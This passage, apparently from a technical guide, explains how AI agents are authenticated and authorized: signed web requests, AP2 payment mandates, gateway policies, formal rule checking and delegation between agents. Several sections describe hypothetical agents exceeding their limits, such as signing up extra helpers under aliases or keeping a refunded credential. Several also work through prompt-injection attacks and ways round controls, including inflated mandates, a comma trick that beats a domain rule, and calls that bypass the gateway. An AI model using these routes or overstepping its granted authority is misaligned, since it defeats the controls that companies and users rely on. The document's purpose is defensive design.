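A service can accept the Workload Authorization Grant only if an administrator has already decided to trust the agent's issuer, which most websites haven't done for most agents. Suppose the reporting agent needs market prices from a research firm's public website, where the sales company has no account. The agent can identify itself with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests. If the employee then wants the agent to buy one of the firm's studies, the firm also needs evidence that a person authorized the purchase, which a signed web request doesn't provide.

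### How a website recognises an agent

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their IP address or by the User-Agent line, which names the program making the request. Any program can copy another's User-Agent line. IP addresses are harder to fake, but an agent in the cloud often uses addresses that belong to the cloud provider. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signing each request instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a network provider that delivers and filters traffic for websites, and Major works at Google. Their method works like this:

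1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site's domain and the address of the public key, and it has an expiry time.
3. The site, or the network provider in front of it, fetches the public key from that address unless it already has a recent copy.
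4. It checks the signature.
5. The site decides whether to answer, using the key's address to identify the agent in its logs and rules.

A signed request for the price page might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```http
GET /prices HTTP/1.1
Host: research-firm.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.sales-company.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
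    created=1796375400;expires=1796375460;
    keyid="b7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2Yt...:
```

The `@authority` entry stands for the site's domain, so the signature fails at any other site. This one expires after a minute.

OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, and Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer from about May 2026. The explainer lists Cloudflare, Vercel and AWS's web firewall as verifiers. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* also lists Google Cloud Fraud Defense. The lists have probably grown since then. The IETF working group was due to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026, but the protocol was still a working-group draft in September.

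### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. The site still has to know whose address it is. If the key is in a reserved location on a domain, the site can at least conclude that the domain's owner vouches for the key. If OpenAI signs an agent's request, the research firm can recognise OpenAI's address but doesn't learn which company or person sent the agent.

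Meunier and Major deliberately leave users out, advising against tying a key to one person because websites could use it to track that person. An agent can add a signed statement of its purpose, but the site has to trust the operator that the statement is true. Neither the signature nor an attested credential protects against prompt injection.

A signature that covers only the domain can also be replayed. Anyone who copies the request for the price page could reuse its signature to submit an order form at the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, which is long for an agent that can create a new signature for every request. The agent can prevent this reuse by also signing the request's method and path. The basic signature doesn't cover a form's contents, so the agent must also sign a hash of them to protect them.

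An operator cannot revoke a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its published list, but a site that keeps a copy of the list for a day may accept the key for another day. A dishonest operator can abandon a blocked address and publish a key at a new one. Web Bot Auth is therefore most useful for operators who want websites to recognise them.

### Who decides which agents may use the web

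A website can check signatures itself or have its network provider check them. If a few large providers blocked unsigned requests by default, or admitted only agents on an approved list, they could shut an agent out of much of the web. A small developer might then need approval from companies that run competing agents.

Meunier and Major's draft addresses part of this concern. Any developer can publish a key, and any site can check signatures, without going through a network provider. The draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and it says that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything. It lets each site decide whom to admit.

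This limits what the protocol requires, but not the default settings that a network provider chooses for its customers. Meunier also co-wrote a separate draft on registries that list agents' key addresses. These registries would save websites work, but if most sites relied on the same few, the companies maintaining them would in practice decide which agents can access those sites. That concern would remain unless sites could easily override a registry's list.

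### Buying a study for no more than $200

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to show what a user authorized an agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one authorizes a specific purchase.

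Suppose the research firm will release a study overnight, and the employee wants the agent to buy it for no more than $200. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one copy of the study from this firm, and an open payment mandate for up to $200 to the same firm. Both contain the agent's public key and an expiry time.
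2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the conditions to the employee. The employee approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
3. The employee goes home. When the study appears, the firm sends the agent a signed checkout with a price of $199.
4. The agent creates a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Each contains a hash of the firm's checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The agent signs both with its private key.
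5. The employee's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the open and closed payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The firm receives the token and the checkout mandates, and checks them against its current checkout and the employee's conditions.
7. The firm's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

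If the price rises to $205, the credential provider must refuse. Someone who steals the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key. A payment mandate for this study fails at another checkout because the hashes differ.

The conditions on the goods offer less protection against a dishonest seller, because the seller checks them itself. If the seller sends a different study, the credential provider may not notice, since it normally sees only the payment mandate. The employee would then have to dispute the charge, using the signed mandates as evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to verify this evidence but leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

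Separating the mandates keeps the price limit out of the checkout mandate, so the merchant doesn't automatically learn that it could charge more. However, AP2 lets one company fill several roles, and a merchant that processes its own payments would see the limit.

The firm and the credential provider also need a reason to trust the signature on the open mandates. The employee can sign with a credential from a bank or another issuer, and this credential works with any agent. Otherwise, the agent's provider signs for the employee, and every merchant and wallet must decide whether to trust that provider. The second option is simpler to set up but again requires many separate trust relationships.

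A mandate, like an access token, can outlast the authority behind it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose checking the company's current rules immediately before each payment. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system.

### Replay and context binding

An agent that gets no answer from a merchant may send the same request again. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, found that the first version of AP2 gave mandates an expiry time but didn't require merchants to accept each one only once. A retry could therefore lead to a second charge, and someone who found a mandate in a log could cause one on purpose. The researchers also found that context binding was weak, so a mandate meant for one merchant could work at another if they shared a payment processor and nobody checked that the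 mandate matched the merchant.

One proposal would place a checkpoint between agents and merchants. Each mandate would contain a signed hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action. The checkpoint would recalculate the hash from the actual request and reject the request if the two hashes differed. It would also record each mandate's single-use number and reject any request that reused one.

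In the researchers' simulation, the checkpoint stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. Both checks were necessary, because a single-use number doesn't stop someone from using a mandate for the first time at the wrong merchant. A system that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. We can't infer much about real merchants from that comparison, because they may already detect duplicate orders.

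Google released AP2 version 0.2 in April 2026 with defences against replay and support for purchases made while the user is away. An agent must not reuse an open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but credential providers and payment processors don't have to reject overlapping purchases. An attacker who took over the agent's code and key could therefore make it approve two $199 checkouts, each within the limit, and spend $398. The credential provider can prevent this by tracking which open mandates have already led to a payment.

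### Manipulation before the user signs

AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. If the employee has approved the right conditions, a hidden instruction can't raise the limit or redirect the payment to another firm. But the agent drafts those conditions, so a hidden instruction on the product page could make it write $2,000 instead of $200, and an employee who approved without reading would give the attacker a valid mandate.

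In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one type of deployment. They scored manipulation before signing at 7.2 out of 10. Replay scored 6.3 when each side used one agent, and rose to 6.7 when each used several, because several agents can use the same authorization at once. The scores involve a lot of judgement, but ranking manipulation above replay makes sense because software can reject a repeated mandate much more easily than it can tell what the employee meant.

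The risk also depends on how the agents are connected. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent use the same MCP server to look up products and prices, an attacker who controls that server can mislead both. In a marketplace, the employee may approve a purchase without knowing which seller will supply it. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 and demonstrated their attacks on a test system, so it isn't yet clear how often real users would notice a bad mandate.

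### What other payment systems authenticate

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly authenticates the agent. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it uses Web Bot Auth and the signature standard on which that is built, whereas AP2 also records what the user agreed to buy and under what conditions. With Visa's protocol, the research firm could recognise the agent at its checkout, but the agent's signature alone wouldn't prove that the employee had set a $200 limit.

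The Agentic Commerce Protocol, created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, connects an agent to a merchant's checkout. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes checkout sessions, which hold the cart, and a way to pass on the buyer's payment token. The token authenticates the right to charge a payment method, but it doesn't by itself prove that the buyer saw the cart, so the merchant depends on the agent's platform to have shown the cart correctly.

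AgentCore payments, which AWS built with Coinbase and Stripe, lets agents pay for APIs, MCP servers, web content and other agents' services. It authenticates the wallet the agent pays from and applies spending controls, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which announced a preview in May 2026. A company could use it to let an agent buy data for a few cents without human approval. The controls protect the company's budget, but the seller doesn't necessarily learn which employee the agent is buying for.

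Card companies are trying to connect some of these systems, and *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on one such effort. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for comment. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do.

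New protocols are still appearing, such as the Personal Agent Protocol led by Meta and Sierra (クラウド Watch, *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win. Until support for these protocols is widespread, merchants will often be unable to read the mandate that limits an agent. AP2 lets the agent use an ordinary checkout in that case, but the merchant then has no signed record of the employee's limit.

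## Rules checked when access is granted and at each tool call

An AP2 wallet compares a purchase with the employee's limit before any money moves. A company can also check its agents' other actions, at two points. When an agent requests a token or a role, the identity system can check which agent is making the request and what access it requested, but not what the agent will do with that access. When the agent later calls a tool, a gateway can check the details of the call, such as the text of an email and the recipient's address.

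### Conditional Access for agents

Conditional Access, Entra's rules for logins, can require a person to give a second proof of identity. An agent can't supply one, so the rules for agents work mainly by blocking access. An administrator chooses which agents a rule covers, such as all those made from one blueprint, and which services it protects. For example, a rule might block all but a few approved agents from the payroll system.

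Entra applies the rules when an agent identity or an agent's user account requests a token for a service. In the autonomous flow described earlier, that is the request for the database token. The rules don't cover the request for the intermediate token T1, which no service would accept anyway.

A rule can also depend on risk. Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's system for spotting suspicious logins, raises an agent's risk level if, for example, the agent asks for services it doesn't normally use or suddenly logs in far more often. A rule can refuse tokens to any agent with a high risk level. Agent 365 also keeps a dynamic risk score for each agent.

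A risk level is based only on what an agent has already done. Suppose the reporting agent gets an hour-long token at 09:00, reads a hidden instruction at 09:05 and starts copying the sales table. Entra has recorded only the agent's usual login to the database. Even if another signal raises the agent's risk level at 09:10, the rule blocks only its next request for a token, and the database may accept the current token until 10:00. Conditional Access is therefore more useful against a thief who uses a stolen credential in an unusual way than against a hijacked agent that uses its normal access.

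### Temporary roles and outer boundaries

Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is Entra's system for roles that people hold only when they need them. An administrator makes someone eligible for a role, and that person later requests it and gives a reason. A colleague may have to approve the request, and the role expires after a few hours. Microsoft's preview extends these just-in-time roles to agents.

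The reporting agent might need such a role once a quarter, to write final totals back to the sales table. For the rest of the quarter it could only read, so neither a thief nor a hidden instruction could use it to change the figures. While the role is active, the agent can change any figure the role covers. An approver sees the requested role and the stated reason, but not the changes the agent will make. If the agent writes the reason, a hidden instruction can also influence what the approver reads.

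Google Cloud's Principal Access Boundary limits which resources a principal can reach, whatever roles it holds. An administrator lists the permitted resources, such as the sales department's project, and attaches the list to a set of principals that includes a reporting agent. If someone gives the agent a role in the finance project by mistake, Google Cloud still refuses its requests there. The boundary doesn't grant access, so the agent also needs a role in the sales project.

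Google Cloud checks the boundary each time the agent requests a resource, not when it issues a token. The check covers only the resource and the type of access, so it can't separate harmful queries from sensible ones. It also applies only to Google Cloud resources, and only to the permissions that Google has brought under the boundary. Once the agent has read the sales table, VPC Service Controls (Google Cloud's service perimeters), not the boundary, control where the data goes.

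### One email through AgentCore Gateway

Policy, a feature of AgentCore Gateway, checks each tool call against the company's rules before the tool runs. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced it as a set of controls that are outside the agent's code and deterministic, meaning the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. AWS previewed Policy in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026.

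AWS recommends such outside controls because prompt injection can override instructions given to the model.

Suppose the mailing agent sends its email through a tool behind the gateway. Its MCP call contains this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "MailTarget___send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "anna@sales-company.example",
      "subject": "Third-quarter sales",
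      "body": "..."
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway handles the call as follows:

1. It checks the access token that came with the call and reads the caller's claims.
2. It passes the claims, the tool's name and the arguments to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine evaluates the company's rules, which are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS.
4. If at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, the gateway sends the call on to the mail tool. Otherwise the agent gets a refusal and the tool never runs.

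A rule that lets the mailing agent write only to company addresses might look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/reports"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("client_id") &&
  principal.getTag("client_id") == "mailing-agent" &&
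  context.input.to like "*@sales-company.example"
};
```

The first part names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The conditions after `when` require the caller's token to belong to the mailing agent and the recipient's address to end with the company's domain. The asterisk matches any characters.

| | Call to a colleague | Call that follows a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` in the token | `mailing-agent` | `mailing-agent` |
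| Tool | `MailTarget___send_email` | `MailTarget___send_email` |
| `to` | `anna@sales-company.example` | `reports@outside.example` |
| Does the `permit` rule match? | Yes | No, because of the address |
| Result | Allow | Deny |

Even without a rule forbidding the second email, the gateway refuses it because no rule permits it. The text that misled the agent doesn't affect this decision, however persuasive it is. But the rule for sending email checks only the recipient, so it would let the agent send the whole salary list to Anna, or to a company mailing list with outside members.

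Amazon says administrators can describe a rule in everyday language instead of writing Cedar by hand, and that the gateway checks calls within milliseconds. When Classmethod asked for order information to be viewable but not changeable, the console produced a `permit` rule for reading orders and a `forbid` rule for creating and updating them. Classmethod found this convenient for a first draft but couldn't tell how complicated a request the console could handle.

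### The same email through Google's Agent Gateway

Google's Agent Gateway can use Identity-Aware Proxy (IAP) to decide whether an agent may call a tool. IAP is a Google Cloud service that checks the caller's identity and permissions before a request reaches an application. The agent proves its identity to the gateway with its certificate. IAP then looks for an access rule that lets the agent use the tool it is calling.

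One way to restrict the recipients is to offer two mail tools, one whose code accepts only company addresses and one that can email anyone. The administrator lets the mailing agent use only the first. When the agent calls it to write to Anna, IAP finds a matching rule, the gateway forwards the call and the tool sends the email. If a hidden instruction makes the agent call the unrestricted tool, IAP finds no rule for that agent and tool, so the gateway refuses the call.

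If the agent instead gives the restricted tool an outside address, the gateway forwards the call and the tool itself has to reject it. This arrangement depends on the tool's programmer having written the check correctly, whereas the Cedar rule checks the address at the gateway. But it keeps the access rule simple, and an administrator can quickly see which agents may write to outsiders.

### How Greenlight checks the rules themselves

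A company with hundreds of rules can't easily tell whether they contradict each other or leave a gap. AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on December 1, 2026, checks the rules before they take effect. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

1. The company chooses material for a language model to work from, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
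2. The model drafts formal rules.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning to look for conflicting rules and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team reviews each proposed change and can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. The agent can reach only the tools and network destinations that the team has allowed.

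Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and facts. AWS already uses it to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. To check an agent, a program called a solver takes a requirement, such as "sales figures never leave the company", and searches for a series of tool calls that would break the requirement even though the rules permit them. If the solver proves that no such series exists, the requirement holds for every case in its model of the system.

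The search can find problems that a person reading the rules one by one would miss. Suppose the rules let the reporting agent read the sales table, save files to the drive and create public links to files there. Each permission looks harmless, but together they let the agent publish the sales figures without sending an email. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), considers the search for such combinations one of Greenlight's main additions to AgentCore Policy, which already enforced rules outside the agent.

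Showing that a rule holds in one scenario is a poor reason to trust it in any other, although *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes that reasoning to AWS. Unlike a test of one scenario, a proof covers every scenario the model can represent, so its assumptions matter a great deal.

### What a proof assumes

AWS illustrates a proved rule with an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. According to *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026), Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds.

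Someone has to define "stranded" before a solver can check a rule that uses the word. The formal rule might forbid the agent to cancel a booking before the airline's system confirms a new one. A proof would then establish that the agent can't make those two calls in the wrong order. But the agent could follow this rule, book a flight that leaves three days later, and still leave the passenger stuck at the airport.

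The Cedar rule for email has a similar gap. If the mail tool accepts several recipients separated by commas, an attacker can make the agent send the figures to `reports@outside.example,anna@sales-company.example`. The rule permits this because the text ends with the company's domain. A solver could prove that every permitted `to` field ends with that domain without revealing the mistake. The company has to notice that the field can hold more than one address and change the tool or the rule.

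Dickson makes the general point that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not that it is the right rulebook. He also lists narrower assumptions, and credits AWS's documentation with stating them openly:

- Greenlight assumes that tools report accurately what they did. If an identity check wrongly reports a customer as verified, the proof doesn't cover the error.
- It doesn't know who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information.
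- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- The permission check covers the runtime and gateway that the company names, and doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different gateway.
- Some checks end without an answer.

Some policies are unsuited to translation into formal rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, notes that a finance department can set a precise refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Greenlight's language model will probably produce a formal rule for that kind of instruction too, and reviewers should be most suspicious of those drafts.

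An AWS director quoted by Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, promises "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That is a reasonable claim about whether the gateway applies a formal rule to the calls it receives, but it doesn't cover how often the company gets the result it wanted. Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a log-only mode first, give each rule a named owner, check every assumption attached to a result, and keep a person involved in actions that nobody can undo.

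Greenlight doesn't yet support multi-agent systems, though AWS plans to add this. The reporting agent and the mailing agent together form such a system, so for now a company would have to reason about the handover between them itself.

### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway can refuse only the calls it receives. Brooker (2026) describes each cloud agent session as a sealed box, with the gateway as "the singular hole in the box". That is accurate only if the company has closed every other way out. If the mailing agent's code can open its own internet connections and holds a password for the mail server, a hidden instruction can make it send the email directly, without the Cedar rule being checked.

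The agent's code can bypass the gateway by using the drive token it gets from AgentCore Identity directly at the drive. To prevent this, the company can block the agent's other network routes or, as with Google Cloud's auth manager, let only the gateway use the credentials. Restricting the credentials to the gateway also protects against a copied token.

### Harmless calls that add up to harm

According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), ordinary AgentCore rules, like the Cedar rule above, ignore earlier calls by design, which keeps decisions fast and provable. But such rules can't catch an agent that looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different one, or that places many orders each just below the approval limit. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) adds that a call can become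 dangerous because of what the agent has just read from an untrusted source.

In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which depend on earlier calls in a session. They use Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these policies can require a person's approval before an action, limit how often the action runs, or keep a running total below a budget. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier balance check returned, so it can't use an account number it made up.

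The sales company could adapt this to let the mailing agent write only to addresses that the staff directory returned earlier in the session. The rule would then block an address taken from a hidden line in a file. If it required an exact match, it would also block the text with two addresses and a comma. Another rule could forbid public links once the agent has opened a file that outsiders can edit. This is a milder version of the rule relayed by David C, which lowers a model's privileges to match the text it reads.

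To group related calls, the gateway uses a session identifier that the company's application sends with each request. According to AWS, the gateway ties the session to the caller's authenticated identity. If the application starts a new session halfway through a task, the rules no longer take the earlier calls into account. The history also lacks anything the agent did outside the gateway. When a call passes from the gateway to another agent and back, AgentCore carries the session along, but only within one AWS account and Region. If another department runs the mailing agent in its own account, the gateway there will have no record that the reporting agent opened a suspicious file.

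AWS also added rate limits to the gateway in August. They cap each user's requests, the tokens models process for them, and the time their connections stay open, all per second or per minute. These limits contain an agent that keeps retrying a failing tool, but they do little against one that leaks a file every few minutes.

### When an approved call returns new authority

A call that follows the rules can also give an agent more power by returning something such as a password, an account, a virtual machine or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The price, payment and delivery receipt are all correct, but the provider has attached an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. A gateway that checked only the request and the receipt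 would approve the purchase, because those records look the same whether the credential is narrow or broad. Zhu and Wang prove that no monitor limited to such records can reliably tell the two apart.

A spending limit doesn't solve this. In another example, an agent is allowed only one active helper but uses four aliases to sign up four free ones, so it spends nothing. In a third, the agent gets a refund for a purchase but keeps the credential that came with it, so it still has access.

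Cloud providers already cover part of the problem. AWS, for instance, separates permission to launch a virtual machine from permission to give it a particular role. Zhu and Wang want a check that works across providers and for every kind of resource. It has six stages:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to acquire something, and the system checks whether it may.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside whatever the request will use up, such as part of a budget.
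3. **Dispatch.** It sends the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** It locks away whatever the provider returns, so that the agent can't use it yet.
5. **Resolve.** It reads the provider's own records to find out what the resource can really do.
6. **Activate.** It decides whether the agent may have this resource, given everything else the agent already holds.

The last decision must cover the agent's resources together. A company might let an agent hold either a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing to the web, but not both. Checking each credential separately would allow the pair. Zhu and Wang therefore represent everything the agent has acquired as a graph that records which resources came from which, and test the whole graph against the company's limits. They require the limits to be downward closed, meaning that if a collection of resources is acceptable,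 any smaller or weaker version of it is too.

After activation, the agent gets a handle instead of the credential itself. The handle is a reference that works only through a broker, which checks each use again and issues a permit for that use alone. If the company revokes the original permission, the handle stops working.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties under stated assumptions, including that an agent can't gain authority by splitting a purchase into parts and that a refund can't make an old credential valid again. They also tested the design on five classes of resource. It accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separate checker rejected all 89 records they had tampered with. In another test, they connected MCP calls to Docker, software that runs programs in containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started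 a container without authorization.

These tests were small and used cases the researchers chose, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software follows the design. The design's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Every acquisition and later use must pass through the broker, so calls that bypass it are again a problem. The provider's records must also be authentic and complete enough to determine what a resource can do. The researchers compared 1,248 pairs of data fields from five sources and found that none of the 32 units they examined supplied everything the check needs.

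If the records are missing or ambiguous, the system keeps the resource in quarantine. This is safe, but with today's records an agent could often pay for a machine and then be unable to use it. Companies can get part of the benefit sooner by letting agents create resources only from templates whose roles an administrator has set in advance.

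## Passing authority from one agent to another

After writing the summary, the reporting agent asks the mailing agent to send it to Anna, a colleague. A gateway can check the recipient's address, but the email service also has to identify whose authority the mailing agent is using. That depends on the credential the mailing agent presents.

### Three ways to hand over the email

The reporting agent could forward the employee's token for the email service. This is impersonation, so the service would apply the employee's permissions with no indication that an agent was involved. If the token also allows reading mail, the mailing agent could read the employee's inbox. Forwarding a token that names the reporting agent is no better, because the log would attribute the mailing agent's actions to the reporting agent. The mailing agent also couldn't use that token if it works only with the reporting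 agent's private key.

The mailing agent could instead use its own account. The email service could then verify which agent is calling and apply that agent's limits, but it would have no evidence that an employee asked for the email. If the mailing agent accepts every request from the reporting agent, it becomes a confused deputy. A trainee who isn't allowed to email customers could ask for a report and have the mailing agent send it to a customer.

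A new token for this one job is usually safer. It takes two rounds of token exchange:

1. The reporting agent exchanges the employee's token for one addressed to the mailing agent, with permission only to send email.
2. It passes this token to the mailing agent along with the summary.
3. The mailing agent sends the token to the authorization server with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token for the email service.
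4. The server issues a token that names the employee and the mailing agent and permits only sending.
5. The email service checks the token and sends the summary.

| What the email service can verify | Employee's token, forwarded | Mailing agent's own account | New, narrower token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the agent is using | The employee's | The mailing agent's | The employee's |
| Which agent is calling | No | Yes | Yes |
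| Limits set for this task | Only those already in the token | No | Yes |
| That the employee wanted this text sent | No | No | No |

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends carrying the user's identity through the whole chain of calls as signed claims. It warns against letting an agent take on the user's role, because that would bring back the problems of impersonation. It is still reasonable for an agent to use its own account for a report that runs every Monday with no employee signed in, provided the account can write only to a fixed list of recipients.

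### What an agent card contains

The reporting agent may know nothing about the mailing agent beforehand. Under A2A, each agent publishes a file called an agent card. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the card as covering who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. In Google Cloud's format, the `skills` field lists the agent's abilities and `securitySchemes` lists the kinds of credential it supports. The `security` field specifies which of these a caller must present, and the publisher can sign the card in `signatures`.

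The handover then works like this:

1. The reporting agent downloads the card from a standard address on the mailing agent's domain.
2. It reads that the mailing agent requires an OAuth token from the company's identity provider.
3. It gets the token by some means outside A2A.
4. It sends the summary in a message, with the token in the header of the web request.
5. The mailing agent authenticates the request and opens a task, A2A's unit of work, which has an ID and a status.
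6. The reporting agent follows the task until the mailing agent marks it as complete.

A2A requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), version 1.0 also requires an authorization check on every operation, so a caller that asks for a list of tasks gets only the tasks it is allowed to see. This keeps other agents from accessing the reporting agent's tasks, but if the mailing agent recognises only the reporting agent and not the employee it is acting for, one employee's request could still return the status of a colleague's email.

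A2A leaves the harder decisions to developers. The message doesn't identify the user, so developers have to choose a token that does. They also have to decide which permissions each skill needs and what the mailing agent may do with the authority it receives. An agent card isn't enough to establish that an agent can be trusted, because the agent's operator writes the card. Otsuka and colleagues point out that nobody else vouches for the model behind the card or for how the agent behaves. A signature shows who published the card, but a dishonest operator can sign a false one.

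### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that each step in a chain may only keep or reduce the authority passed to it. If S₀ is the set of permissions the employee has, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets passed to three agents in turn, the rule is:

S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Suppose the mailing agent asks a third agent, the directory agent, to look up Anna's address:

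| Holder | Permissions | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Employee (S₀) | `sales.read`, `sales.write`, `files.read`, `directory.read`, `mail.read`, `mail.send` | |
| Reporting agent (S₁) | `sales.read`, `files.read`, `directory.read`, `mail.send` | `sales.write`, `mail.read` |
| Mailing agent (S₂) | `directory.read`, `mail.send` | `sales.read`, `files.read` |
| Directory agent (S₃) | `directory.read` | `mail.send` |

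If a hidden instruction makes the directory agent request `mail.read`, the authorization server must refuse, because the mailing agent never had that permission. A server that checked the request only against the employee's permissions would allow it.

The server should limit the permissions each agent receives, rather than rely on the agents to hand over as few as possible. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Neha Rungta of AWS as saying that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions". The server can grant an agent only the permissions that the agent requests, that the previous agent held, and that the company ever allows this agent to have. If the mailing agent passes on both of its permissions, the directory agent still gets only `directory.read`, as long as the company has set that as the directory agent's maximum.

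Many developers have to build their own way to narrow permissions when one agent passes authority to another. Okta says the software frameworks for connecting models and tools typically don't do this automatically, so each further agent inherits the original authority.

Because of attenuation, the reporting agent needs `mail.send` to pass it on, even though it never sends email itself. An attacker who took over the agent might use that permission to send email directly. The company can prevent this by giving the reporting agent `mail.send` only in a token addressed to the mailing agent, because the email service would reject that token.

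Comparing scope names is also not enough to check some limits. Permission to email Anna is narrower than permission to email anyone, but both may appear as `mail.send`. The server therefore has to compare recipients, files and expiry times as well as actions.

Even a correct comparison of authority doesn't limit how much agents do in total. Suppose the employee allows one email, and the reporting agent passes that permission to two mailing agents. Neither has more authority than the reporting agent had, but together they can send two emails. To prevent this, the agents need a shared counter. Zhou and Zhang propose Bounded Agents, which tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on actions one at a time. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous requests when only one email remains.

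Attenuation also applies only to the authority that agents pass along. If the directory agent has its own account that can read salaries, it can still read them for anyone who can send it a request.

### Nested actor claims

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, can record a chain of agents by placing one `act` claim inside another. The token that the mailing agent presents to the email service might look like this:

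```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.sales-company.example",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://sales-company/mail/mailing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://sales-company/reports/reporting-agent"
    }
  },
  "aud": "https://mail.sales-company.example",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796375700
}
```

The outer `act` claim names the mailing agent, which is making the call, and the inner one names the reporting agent, which acted before it. The authorization server signs the whole token, so neither agent can remove itself from the record.

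But the nested claims don't limit what the mailing agent can do. Under the standard, services base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main claims, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company has just blocked the reporting agent, the email service would still accept this token. To prevent this, the company has to stop the exchange at the authorization server or add its own rule.

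RFC 8693 also lets the server decide which permissions to issue. A badly configured server could receive a token for `mail.send` and return one that also includes `mail.read`, because the employee and the mailing agent are both allowed to read mail. The new token would record the chain correctly but break the subset rule.

The record can also have gaps. If another agent started the work by sending the reporting agent a plain text request, without a token exchange, that agent wouldn't appear in the record. An investigator should treat the chain as a list of token exchanges, which may leave out some agents that influenced the email.

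### What Google, AWS and Microsoft enforce

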